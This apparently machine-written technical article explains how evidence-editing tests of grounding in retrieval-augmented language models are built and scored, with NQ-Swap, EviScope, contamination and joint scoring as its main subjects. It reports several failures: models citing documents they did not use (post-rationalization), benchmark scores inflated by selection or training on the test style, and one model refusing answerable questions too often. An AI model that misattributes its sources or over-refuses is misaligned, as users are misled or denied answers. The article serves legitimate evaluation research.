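# Building and validating held-out evidence-editing tests of grounding in language models

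## What an evidence-editing test is and why it needs held-out material

An evidence-editing test is an experiment on a language model that answers questions from documents. The tester keeps the question the same, changes the documents, and compares the model's answers. The documents or passages given to the model with the question are called the *evidence*. Many products supply evidence through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds passages that may be relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. People who ask such a system legal or medical questions usually want answers that come from the passages, because they can check the passages.

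The model also has a second source. Training on a large body of text leaves many facts recoverable from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can often answer a question without any evidence. This is its *closed-book answer*. When the closed-book answer agrees with the evidence, we can't tell from the output which one the model used. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, illustrate this with one-sentence documents. A model asked for the capital of France answers Paris whether it reads "The capital of France is Paris" or "Snow melted slowly on the hills". If the document says the capital is Tokyo, the two sources give different answers, so we can tell which one the model used. When instructed to prefer a relevant document to their own knowledge, the four models in the study gave the document's false answer for at least 92% of the facts.

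### Support and dependence

"The answer comes from the document" can mean that the evidence supports the answer, so that a reader with only the passage could arrive at it. It can also mean that the answer depends on the evidence, so that a different passage would have led the model to a different reply. A *grounded answer* meets both conditions.

Support is a relation between two texts. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls it corroborative attribution and points out that the same sources would support a sentence no matter which model wrote it. Contributive attribution concerns what caused the output. The 2023 paper applied that term to training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applied it to the passages in a model's input. A passage can support an answer without causing it, as may have happened in the Paris example, or cause an answer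 it does not support if the model misreads it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The model may have used that document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then found a document to match, which they call post-rationalization. The user sees the same text in both cases. To test for this, they took short phrases that Command R+, a model Cohere trained for grounded answers, had cited in earlier replies, appended them to other documents, and ran the model again. Command R+ cited the edited document in 12% of cases when the phrase was added to a random document, and in 57% when it was added to a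 relevant document that the model had previously left uncited. These results show that a matching phrase can lead a model to cite a document, but they come from one model in a test designed to induce the fault, so they are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

Asking the model for its source does not establish whether it used the document either. Afendulev and colleagues let a model answer, then replaced the document in its cache (the stored intermediate results that later words draw on) and asked where the answer had come from. None of the reports changed. When they instead copied in the cached state of the same question and answer from a run with a different kind of document, every eligible report followed the copied state. The report therefore depends on a trace left when the model answers. The experiments do not show whether this trace records that the model used the document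 or only that a usable document was there. Editing the evidence before the model answers avoids this problem because the tester then needs only the answers.

### One passage, five edits

Suppose a test pairs the question "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" with a passage containing the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." That sentence is the *target claim*, the statement that answers the question. Each kind of change to the evidence is an *edit type*, and each edited version is a *variant*. The expected replies below assume a prompt that tells the model to answer only from the documents and to point out when they lack the answer or contradict each other.

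| Edit | Evidence after the edit | Expected reply | What a plain "1889" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the year | The passage gives 1894 | 1894 | The model answered from memory |
| Delete the sentence | The passage describes the tower but gives no opening year | The evidence does not give the year | The model answered from memory, truly but without support |
| Add a contradicting document | One document gives 1889, another 1894 | The documents disagree | The model passed over the conflict; its source is unclear |
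| Paraphrase the sentence | "The tower first admitted the public in 1889" | 1889 | Correct; its source is unclear |
| Add an irrelevant passage | The original passage and one about penguins | 1889 | Correct; its source is unclear |

In the first row, 1894 is the *replacement answer*, the one the edited evidence supports. A *memory answer* is the original answer, given by the model even though the edited evidence no longer supports it. The *follow rate* is the share of edited cases in which the model gives the replacement answer. An *abstention* is a reply that the evidence is not enough.

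A model that ignored its documents and always answered 1889 would pass the paraphrase and the irrelevant passage. The replacement and the deletion test whether the answer depends on the documents. The paraphrase and the irrelevant passage catch the opposite fault, an answer that changes when the facts have not. Scores on the two groups can differ widely. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, tried six types of edit on an agent that searches and reads before it answers. The agent responded correctly to 92% of the paraphrases, but averaged 69% over the four types of edit that changed the meaning.

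The row for the contradicting document is the most debatable. In *EviScope*, Deswal (2026) counts a reply as a success only if it flags the conflict, but acknowledges that a real system might resolve some conflicts from metadata. If the tower's own records gave 1889 and an unsigned web page gave 1894, answering 1889 and explaining why would arguably be better than only reporting the disagreement.

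Replacing the year also assumes that the model remembers 1889. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) therefore limits its probes of this kind to facts that the model recalls correctly with no context, such as the location of a well-known landmark. It also uses pairs of passages that are identical except for one fact, which has a different invented value in each. The model can't have memorized either value, so if it gives the right one for each passage, it must have taken it from that passage. These pairs show that the model can take a fact from a passage, but testing whether the passage overrides a competing memory requires editing a fact the model already knows.

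### A leftover phrase

Suppose the original sentence is longer: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair of 1889." A program that changes only the first year to 1894 makes the sentence contradict itself. If the model then answers 1889, it may have ignored the passage, or it may have read the whole sentence and relied on the date of the fair. The *scorer*, meaning whatever decides how an answer counts (a string match, a judge model or a person), records the reply as an answer from memory in both cases. A scorer that accepts only 1894 also fails a model that points out the contradiction, even though that model has arguably read the passage best.

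Deswal's rule that every contradicting passage must exclude the original answer would catch this leftover. But a search for "1889" would miss subtler clues. If the passage also says that the fair marked the centenary of the French Revolution, a model that has memorized the date 1789 can still work out the year. Rewriting the whole passage would remove such hints, but as *MemoReason* (2026) describes, regenerated passages can alter the sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning path. The model's answer may then change because the new passage is harder. Entity substitution, which replaces a name or other answer string wherever it occurs, is a compromise between a minimal edit and a full rewrite.

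### How a known test loses its value

Even a flawless set of edits can stop measuring grounding once developers know it. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen because developers collect training text from the web, where public test sets are also posted. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models questions from established reading tests without giving them the documents. GPT-4o, the best of the nine, gave the exact reference answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions and 27% of the MuSiQue questions. Fang and colleagues interpret this as leakage of the tests. Some of it may be, but HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and a model can learn a fact from Wikipedia without training on the test.

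Contamination can raise or lower the score on an evidence-editing test. If the original question leaks with its true answer, training strengthens the model's memory of 1889 and the follow rate may fall. If the edited variants leak with their expected replies, the model can learn to answer 1894 for that passage, which raises the follow rate without any improvement in reading.

Developers can also train a system on the test's style of edit without using any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect more generally in 56 models. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap almost disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every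 model on the same task data. On two further tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format but gained one when the researchers recast the same questions as multiple choice. Practice with multiple choice would explain why the advantage depended on the format, whereas memorising the questions would not.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as malpractice, and a similar view applies to grounding. A system trained on thousands of passages with swapped years may have learned to prefer the passage to its memory, but its score on more swapped years no longer indicates how it will respond when a sentence is deleted. Some writers call this "contamination" too. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counted a model as contaminated if it had seen data from the test's distribution, whether or not it had seen the items. Using the term only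 for exposure to the items themselves is more practical here, because the two problems need different remedies.

Choosing a system by its test score can inflate that score even if nobody trains on the test cases. Suppose a team has twenty versions of a system, each with a true follow rate of 70%, and scores every version on 100 edited cases. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the best of the twenty will score about 78% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Versions of one system tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. It identifies 27 private variants that Meta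 tested there before releasing Llama 4, and shows that choosing which score to publish biases the ranking upwards.

Keeping the test set secret does not prevent this. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that even when the set is hidden and uncontaminated, the developer's choices come to depend on it through the scores alone. How much harm this does in practice is less clear. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of more than a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions that compared the rankings contestants could see throughout with final rankings on separate data and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

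Allouah and Duchi doubt that this reassurance applies to tests with several scores. An evidence-editing test that reports each edit type separately is one such test. They prove that the necessary test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*, when the number of criteria is fixed, but grows with √*k* once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*. They also simulated an attacker who submits thousands of systems to four existing benchmarks. With feedback on individual tasks, the attacker took first place on the reused data but not on held-out data in an average of 95% of trials, compared with 49% with feedback on a single overall score. The attack was deliberate, and they do not claim that ordinary development resembles it.

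Automated development may come closer. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran loops in which a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. They used the same evaluation set every round to choose which change to keep. Under existing selection rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their remedy shows the proposing model only the decision, not the scores. The possible decision histories can then be counted. For ten rounds with two acceptances, there are 45 × 8² = 2,880. A statistical test can account for all of them by requiring stronger evidence for each change. In the experiments, this reduced false acceptances to zero with nearly the same final performance.

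### What a tester can hold out

A *held-out set* is test material that was not available to the people who trained, prompted or selected the system. A tester can hold out different parts of an evidence-editing test, and holding out each part guards against a different problem.

- New questions, say about the opening of a bridge that the public set never mentions, answer contamination. They do not answer training on the edit style if the tester still does nothing but swap years.
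- New source documents also answer contamination, including the case where the model has met the passage but not the question. Documents about events after the end of training have a side effect: the model has no old answer in memory, so the test loses the conflict between memory and passage.
- New replacement answers answer the leak of edited variants, and they are cheap. If the public variant gives 1894 and the private one 1903, a system that replies 1894 to the private passage has given itself away.
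- New edit types answer training on the edit style. Meng and colleagues kept all their edits out of training, and the agent still did worst where the change concerned scope: from a statement that not all six sensors had passed, it concluded that some had.
- New prompt wordings answer practice at a fixed format, the effect behind the multiple-choice results. They also expose a team that has selected its own instructions by their score on the public wording.

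New material protects against selection by score only until developers receive the scores. The direct remedy is to draw new questions and documents for the final comparison after the team has chosen its system. Some benchmark owners keep part of a test private and run the models themselves. This limits contamination, but developers can still use every score they receive to choose between systems.

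Running a held-out test can also expose it, because a tester who queries a commercial model through its provider's servers sends the provider the questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

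## Replacing the answer in a passage: the Natural Questions study

Swapping one answer for another is simple enough for a program to do thousands of times. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) wrote such a program for *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* and applied it mainly to Natural Questions, a public collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages that answer them. Researchers still use the resulting test, usually called NQ-Swap.

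The program keeps only questions whose answer is a named entity, which here means a person, date, number, organization or location. It replaces every mention of that answer in the supporting passage with another entity and records the new entity as the correct answer. One question is whom the US fought in the First World War. In the edited passage, the US declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917, but the model still answered Germany.

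As with the Eiffel Tower passage, some clues can survive the edit, since the date April 1917 still points to Germany. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind by hand, marking the answer in each. They chose the expected entity 82% of the time when the answer had been replaced with a random one of the same type, compared with 91% for unedited passages. A follow rate of 100% is therefore an unrealistic target without stricter consistency checks on the edits.

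### Four kinds of replacement

The program can choose the new entity in several ways. The examples below replace "Saint Peter" in a passage for the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?"

| Replacement | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | Whether a change of name alone disturbs the answer |
| A random answer of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant | Whether the model follows the passage or its memory |
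| A random answer of a different type | The United Nations | Whether the model resists an answer that makes no sense |
| An entity of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | Whether the replacement's fame matters |

The first kind is a control, because both names are correct. The model still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. Strict scoring explains part of this. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these replies, and 16 contained a variant of the original name, which the exact string match rejected.

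The results with nonsensical replacements show that answering from memory is not always a fault. When a name replaced a date or number, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this could give some protection against planted falsehoods.

### The memorization ratio

To summarize the results, Longpre and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly from the unedited passage and asked them again with the edited one. The *memorization ratio* is the number of memory answers divided by the number of memory answers plus replacement answers. Suppose three systems each answer 200 such questions:

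| System | Memory answers | Replacement answers | Neither | Memorization ratio | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 | 80 | 30/120 = 25% | 45% |
| B | 45 | 135 | 20 | 45/180 = 25% | 67.5% |
| C | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10/100 = 10% | 45% |

A and B have the same ratio, although B gives the replacement answer 50% more often. C is A with 20 of its memory answers changed to abstentions. Its ratio is only 10%, even though it gives the replacement answer no more often than A. Users may well prefer C, since an abstention misleads them less than an unsupported answer, but a reader who saw only the ratios would conclude that C was better than A at using the passage.

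The ratio can leave out many replies. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote one result from the 2021 study as 17% memory answers and 47% replacement answers, a ratio of 27%. The other 36% matched neither. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such replies to same-type replacements. In 19 the model had made up an answer, and in 7 it had copied an unrelated phrase from the passage. But string matching had misclassified about a third of the 40, of which 5 were other answers that the passage supported and 8 were variants of the replacement or the original, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

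More recent tests count these cases separately. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) labels each reply as the planted answer, the true answer, an abstention or some other error.

Lai and Huang also fix a weakness in how the 2021 study selected its questions. A model can answer correctly from the unedited passage without having memorized the fact, so a low memorization ratio can mean either that the model favors the passage over its memory or that it has no memory of the fact. Longpre and colleagues found a ratio of 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, but 1.5% on the others. Lai and Huang instead ask every model each question closed-book first. Of 1,825 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3 answered 749 correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 1,422, so a single list of "known" facts would not suit both.

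### What the 2021 models did

Most of the experiments used T5, a text-generating model from Google, fine-tuned on Natural Questions. T5 is much older and smaller than the systems used in 2026, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. On questions whose answers appeared in its training data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

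This trend is not obvious in later chat models. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports follow rates on its own edition of NQ-Swap of 66.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 69.1% for the 13-billion one. The rates for Llama 3 were 70.2% at 8 billion and 73.5% at 70 billion. The comparison is loose because Yu and colleagues did not fine-tune these models on the questions, they prompted the models to use only the references, and a follow rate doesn't measure how many of the remaining replies were memory answers.

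The finding on retrieval has held up better. Longpre and colleagues trained copies of T5 on passages that a search system had ranked first, second and so on. The memorization ratio rose as fewer of the training passages contained the answer. This makes sense because when a passage lacks the answer, the model can reduce its training error only by memorizing or guessing the answer.

They then added edited passages to the training data, amounting to 25% of the original set. The memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions with familiar answers. That drop alone could reflect practice with one kind of edit, since the training and test sets used the same kind. But accuracy also rose on *unedited* questions with unfamiliar answers, from 32.9% to 40.0%, and on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, from 21.4% to 25.8%. So the training probably did improve the model's reading.

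### Editing some or all of many passages

The 2021 models read one passage, but a search system usually returns many. Chen and colleagues therefore tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that can use 100 passages at once. When they replaced the answer in every passage, the memorization ratio was only 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

The number of passages seems to have mattered mainly during training. A single retrieved passage contained the answer to 48.5% of the questions, while a set of 100 contained it for 88.7%. A reader trained on 100 passages can therefore usually find the answer in them, so training puts less pressure on it to memorize. When Chen and colleagues tested their 100-passage reader with a single passage, the ratio stayed low, at 1.5%.

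The ratio can be low even when the reader often fails to follow the edit. With 50 passages in both training and testing, the ratio was 2.1%, but the reader gave the replacement answer only 50.4% of the time. Almost half its replies matched neither the original answer nor the replacement.

Chen and colleagues next edited only a random half of the passages that mentioned the answer. On average, 16.7 of the 100 passages for a question mentioned it. The reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the replacement 25%. It may not have recalled the original answer from memory, because the unedited passages still supported that answer.

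Chen and colleagues take the imbalance as a sign that the model uses its memory to break ties. A reader with no preference should indeed choose each answer about equally often. But the edited passages may also have been less believable. One replacement made "Heartbreak Hotel" the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Two further results bear on this:

- Among replies that gave one of the two answers, the original's share was 71% when that answer had appeared in the fine-tuning data and still 62% when it had not. Memory from fine-tuning can explain the difference between these figures, but not why the second exceeds 50%.
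- For unfamiliar answers, the share fell to 55% when the replacement was a real answer to another reading of the question. This fits the idea that odd replacements put the reader off, though it rests on fewer than 100 questions.

The choice of passages to edit also mattered. Editing a random quarter of the answer-bearing passages changed the reader's answer in 8% of cases, while editing the highest-ranked quarter changed it in about 30%. With every passage edited except the one it attended to most, the reader still gave the original answer more often (41%) than the replacement (33%). A tester who edits only some of the evidence therefore needs to record which passages changed, as well as how many.

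Chen and colleagues' other edits kept the answer in place but changed the verb so that the passage no longer supported it. For a question about when the Bills last won their division, the edited passage says that the 1995 Bills "did not win" it. Even when the edits covered every sentence containing the answer, the reader with 100 passages still gave the original answer in 71% of cases when the verb was negated, and in 84% to 87% when it was changed to "might win", "will win" or a different verb such as "lost". The same reader had almost never produced a memory answer after a full replacement. It seems to have been copying an entity of the right type from the passage regardless of what the sentence said about it, and such copying produces a high follow rate on NQ-Swap.

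### The same recipe in 2026

Yu and colleagues rebuilt the test with newer tools. GPT-4 wrote a plausible replacement answer into each passage, a program confirmed that the old and new answers were of the same type, and two people checked that the result was fluent and contained a clear conflict. The researchers also removed questions that a baseline model could not answer closed-book. About 8,000 of 12,000 candidates remained.

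Yu and colleagues used this set to evaluate FIDES, a method that runs a model with and without the document and favours words that the document makes more likely. FIDES raised the follow rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 73.5% to 92.5%. The method suits the test unusually well because it pushes the model away from its closed-book answer, which is always wrong in NQ-Swap. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES will also follow false evidence.

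Other projects use the name NQ-Swap for different datasets. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) gives its size as about 4,000 items. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses 500 items and filters out cases where the original and replacement answers mean the same thing. NQ-Swap scores are comparable only if they come from the same version and scorer.

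Anyone can also get the test, since the user pminervini posted a ready-made version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, in February 2024. Some developers now use it to build their methods. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a method that selects internal features of a model using training subsets of NQ-Swap and a second dataset, then adjusts those features to make the model follow edited passages in the same two datasets. The method was therefore developed on the same kind of edit used to test it, even though the training and test items differ. A further test on another dataset is better evidence that the effect generalizes.

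A developer can prepare a model for NQ-Swap without using NQ-Swap itself. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, applied much the same method to TriviaQA and SQuAD, another public reading test, and released 99,094 edited items for training and evaluation. The program took about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. It replaces names mechanically, so a passage about an actor from Chicago now gives his birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois". The training and test items also overlap in their sources. Ju and colleagues split the questions at random, but SQuAD has more than four questions per paragraph on average, so the same paragraph can appear in both groups.

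Yu and colleagues drew new replacement answers, but these protect only against memorized copies of the older edited passages, because both the questions and the recipe are public. Training on swapped names can also fail to carry over to other kinds of conflict. Chen and colleagues used such swaps to train a separate program to detect conflicting passages and withhold the answer. It scored 98.6% on further conflicts of the same kind, but only 13.6% on conflicts between passages that answered different readings of a question.

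## Four versions of the evidence for each question: EviScope

In September 2026, Deswal published EviScope, a test built from 40 SQuAD questions, each with four sets of evidence. The four versions of a question form a *quartet*. A model that simply copies a name from the passage can do well on NQ-Swap, but it would do badly on EviScope because a plain answer is the wrong reply to half of the items.

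Here is an invented quartet for the question "Who designed the town hall?"

| Condition | Evidence | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A passage names Anna Lind as the architect | Anna Lind |
| Noisy | The same passage and a distracting one about the harbour | Anna Lind |
| Insufficient | Passages that don't name the architect | The evidence is not enough |
| Conflicting | One passage names Anna Lind, another names Erik Moe | The passages disagree |

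The *quartet score* is the share of questions for which the model gives the expected reply to all four versions of the evidence. If a model replies "Anna Lind" to the first two versions, abstains on the third, and replies "Anna Lind" again to the fourth, it has given three of the four expected replies, but the question does not count toward its score.

Pairwise scores compare two versions of the same question, which helps locate the fault. This model passes the pair of sufficient and insufficient evidence because it stopped answering once the support was gone. It fails the pair of sufficient and conflicting evidence because its reply stayed the same when the second architect was added. EviScope also distinguishes answering without support, missing a conflict, and choosing the wrong kind of non-answer, such as reporting a disagreement when the passages lack the answer.

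### When a contradiction is not one

Version 1.1 of EviScope repaired the false claims in all 40 conflict passages. A bad conflict passage is worse than a bad distractor because it can make the scorer credit the wrong reply. Suppose the second passage says that Erik Moe designed the town hall's clock tower. Both passages can be true, so a model that answers "Anna Lind" has read them correctly, but the scorer marks it wrong and instead credits a model that reports conflicts by default.

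The same thing happens if Moe designed an earlier town hall on the site, if "Moe" is Lind's married name, or if the passage only reports a rumour about Moe. A usable contradiction therefore has to name a different person in the same role for the same building, and state this outright. It should also leave out the original answer, as Deswal requires.

Programs can check only part of this. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, built false passages from Natural Questions and HotpotQA by swapping the answer for another of the same type. A program replaced every mention and known alias, then searched the edited passage for the original answer. Only 532 of 1,000 questions allowed a clean swap. Setiawan read 200 of the accepted passages and found that 26 were still broken because the replacement was the wrong category for the sentence.

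Under joint scoring, one such flaw can fail a whole quartet. If five of EviScope's 40 conflict passages contradicted nothing, a perfect reader could pass at most 35 quartets, or 87.5%, even though 155 of the 160 items were sound.

### Why the conditions need a joint score

A system can pass any one of these conditions without examining the evidence closely. Four simple habits would score as follows.

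| Habit | Sufficient | Noisy | Insufficient | Conflicting | Average | Quartet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow a passage that offers an answer, otherwise guess | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 50% | 0% |
| Always abstain | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 25% | 0% |
| Always report a conflict | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 25% | 0% |
| Follow a passage that offers an answer, otherwise abstain | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 75% | 0% |

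The last habit is the most deceptive, because an average of 75% looks respectable, and some models come close to it. Setiawan tested three small models, including the Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that Deswal used. One prompt told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. With the supporting passages missing, Qwen and Llama answered less than 1% of the questions. When one of the five passages contained a planted wrong answer, Qwen answered 71% of the Natural Questions items and Llama 74%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages, the rates were 19% and 28%. The instruction seems to have led the models to check whether an answer was present rather than whether it was true.

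It is debatable whether those answers were mistakes. Setiawan expected the models to abstain and counted every answer as a failure. But the other four passages contained no answer, so nothing in the evidence contradicted the planted one. Under the rules of NQ-Swap, the planted answer would have been correct. The models also couldn't usually have caught the error from memory, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. EviScope's conflict condition is fairer in this respect because the model sees both claims.

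Setiawan tried a remedy that asked the model each question a second time without the passages and abstained if a confident closed-book answer differed from the first one. Averaged over the models and datasets, this cut answers to the misleading items from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut answers to items with good evidence from 79.3% to 33.4%. A test with only misleading passages would have shown a large improvement and missed this loss.

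Larger models can have the opposite imbalance. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) built answerable, insufficient and conflicting sets of five documents for each of 2,391 questions. They replaced the real names with invented ones so the models could not rely on memory. The table shows the share of correct decisions by three of the stronger models, averaged over four prompts with instructions for handling such evidence.

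| Model | Answerable | Insufficient | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 66% | 76% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 66% | 94% | 58% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 41% | 97% | 44% |

OLMo was almost perfect when the evidence was insufficient, but partly because it refused too often. It made the right decision on only 41% of answerable items, so it could not have passed more than 41% of the triplets. Qwen3 and gpt-oss had similar overall accuracy, at 70% and 73%, but a developer would need to fix different things in each. Many of the smaller models answered everything, which gave them an accuracy of about one third.

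Scoring matched versions together predates EviScope. *MuSiQue* (2021) paired each question with a sufficient and an insufficient set of paragraphs, and gave a model no credit for the pair if it misjudged whether either set was sufficient. If the model judged both correctly, it received its ordinary score for the answer.

### From 90% to 66%

Joint scores are lower than people tend to expect. Suppose a model gives the expected reply 90% of the time in each of EviScope's four conditions. If success in one condition tells us nothing about success in the others, the chance of passing a quartet is

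0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

or about 66%. On 40 questions, that is roughly 26 quartets.

Success is rarely independent in this way, and the same accuracy can produce very different quartet scores. With 90% accuracy in each condition, the model makes 4 errors per condition, or 16 in all. If they all fall on different questions, 16 quartets fail and 24 pass, for a score of 60%. If they fall on the same 4 questions in every condition, 36 quartets pass, for a score of 90%.

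*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives the general formula. If there are *n* questions in *b* versions each, and a model gives *a* correct replies in total, then the number of questions it passes in every version is at least *a* − *n*(*b* − 1), or zero if that is negative. It is at most *a*/*b*, rounded down.

Errors often cluster because some questions are hard in every version. Johnson and Marasović report that one model answered 67.2% of items correctly on CondaQA, a test of negation that has four versions of each passage. If the model's errors were independent, it would have answered all four items correctly in 20% of the sets, but it did so in 27%.

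A joint score below the independent prediction can instead come from one weak condition, which the average conceals. For example, a model that is right on 90% of answerable items and 20% of conflicting ones has an average accuracy of 55%. Squaring that average predicts that the model passes 30% of the pairs, while multiplying the two separate rates gives 18%.

For this reason, it helps to publish the accuracy in each condition beside the joint score. Two of the systems that Johnson and Marasović compare, a grammatical parser and a reading model, passed similar shares of pairs on their respective tests, 17.3% and 17.6%. But the parser got 55.3% of its individual items right, and the reading model only 40.1%. If successes were independent, the parser would have passed about 31% of its pairs and the reading model about 16%. The reading model therefore did slightly better than expected from its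 accuracy, and the parser did much worse.

Johnson and Marasović generally recommend pairs over larger sets for this kind of comparison, partly because a model that is unusually consistent on two versions can make the whole set look consistent. EviScope's pairwise scores are therefore worth reading alongside its quartet score, though the quartet score better measures whether a system can handle all four situations.

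### Results for three models

Deswal ran Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash under two prompts: a plain one for answering from retrieved passages, and one that added an explicit gate, where the model decides what kind of reply the evidence allows. Each model answered all 160 items under both prompts, giving 960 replies. The models did not see the reference answers.

The gate made the two smaller models much worse:

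| Model | Quartet score, plain prompt | Quartet score, gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.50 (20 of 40) | 0.15 (6 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 (15 of 40) | 0.10 (4 of 40) |

Qwen's answer accuracy was 0.738 under both prompts. A developer who looked only at that number would have concluded that the gate did nothing.

An accuracy of 0.738 corresponds to 59 correct answers out of 80, and EviScope has 80 items that call for an answer, two per question. If the figure is based on those items, 40 of the 59 correct answers under the plain prompt belonged to quartets that Qwen passed, compared with only 12 under the gate. With 59 correct answers across 40 questions, at least 19 questions must have both right, so under the gate Qwen must have failed at least 13 quartets despite answering both answerable versions correctly. The gate seems to have hurt Qwen mainly where the model should have abstained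 or reported a conflict, which are the decisions a gate is supposed to improve.

This does not necessarily mean that the gate made Qwen more likely to mislead people. The quartet score counts abstaining on a conflict instead of reporting it as a failure, the same as naming one of the two architects, but abstaining would be less harmful for most users. A developer choosing between the prompts would therefore also need the count of each kind of failure.

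The drop is too large to blame on an unlucky choice of questions. At least 14 quartets went from pass to fail. Even if all six passes under the gate were on questions Qwen had failed before, 20 quartets would have got worse and 6 better, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But Deswal tested only one wording of the gate, and another might do better. Setiawan also tried a prompt that asked models to reason about the evidence before deciding. Models still answered 37.8% of misleading items, compared with 41.6% under the simpler instruction to abstain, and they abstained unnecessarily more often.

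Gemini reached a joint success rate of 0.944 under both prompts. This appears to be a rate per reply rather than per quartet, because 151 of 160 replies gives 0.944 but no whole number of quartets out of 40 does. It should therefore not be compared with Qwen's 0.50. If the quartet score uses the same standard of success, the formula from Johnson and Marasović puts Gemini's quartet score between 31 and 37 out of 40 (77.5% to 92.5%), which is still far better than the smaller models. Gemini also answered 2 of the 40 conflict items (5%) as if there were no conflict, too few failures to estimate the rate precisely.

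### What a passed quartet leaves open

None of the four conditions requires the model to give a replacement answer. In the sufficient and noisy versions, the expected reply is the true one, which the model may already know. A model could pass by recalling "Anna Lind", checking that the passages mention her and no rival, and then giving that name. It would still depend on the evidence, because it would withhold the answer when the support was missing. But the test doesn't show whether the model would accept a passage that contradicted its memory, which NQ-Swap measures.

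This is a practical concern because the source questions come from SQuAD, which has been public for years. Contamination is therefore likely, and a developer could easily produce thousands more quartets to train on.

The insufficient condition may also be too easy. Deswal builds it from unrelated passages, and a model can reject a passage about penguins without checking whether it answers a question about a town hall. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested this shortcut on the task of judging whether scientific evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to do either. They trained a small classifier with unrelated passages as its examples of insufficient evidence, then tested it on 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was on topic but insufficient. It recognised only 22% of these cases as insufficient and judged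 the claim to be supported in 57%. A classifier trained on closely related but insufficient passages recognised 69%.

The result does not apply directly to EviScope's scores. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B handled the difficult cases well without special training, but failed on them after being trained with a fixed "no evidence" marker as the only example of insufficient evidence. The shortcut is therefore a greater danger for a system trained on easy removals, and a high score from such a system is little evidence of how it handles near misses.

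A harder insufficient condition would keep the subject and remove one necessary fact. *MuSiQue* does this with multi-step questions by picking one step and making sure its answer appears in none of the paragraphs, while keeping passages on related subjects. This makes the expected reply harder to verify, since another passage may still support the answer in different words. One of the researchers judged whether the paragraphs were sufficient for 50 items and disagreed with the official label on 5.

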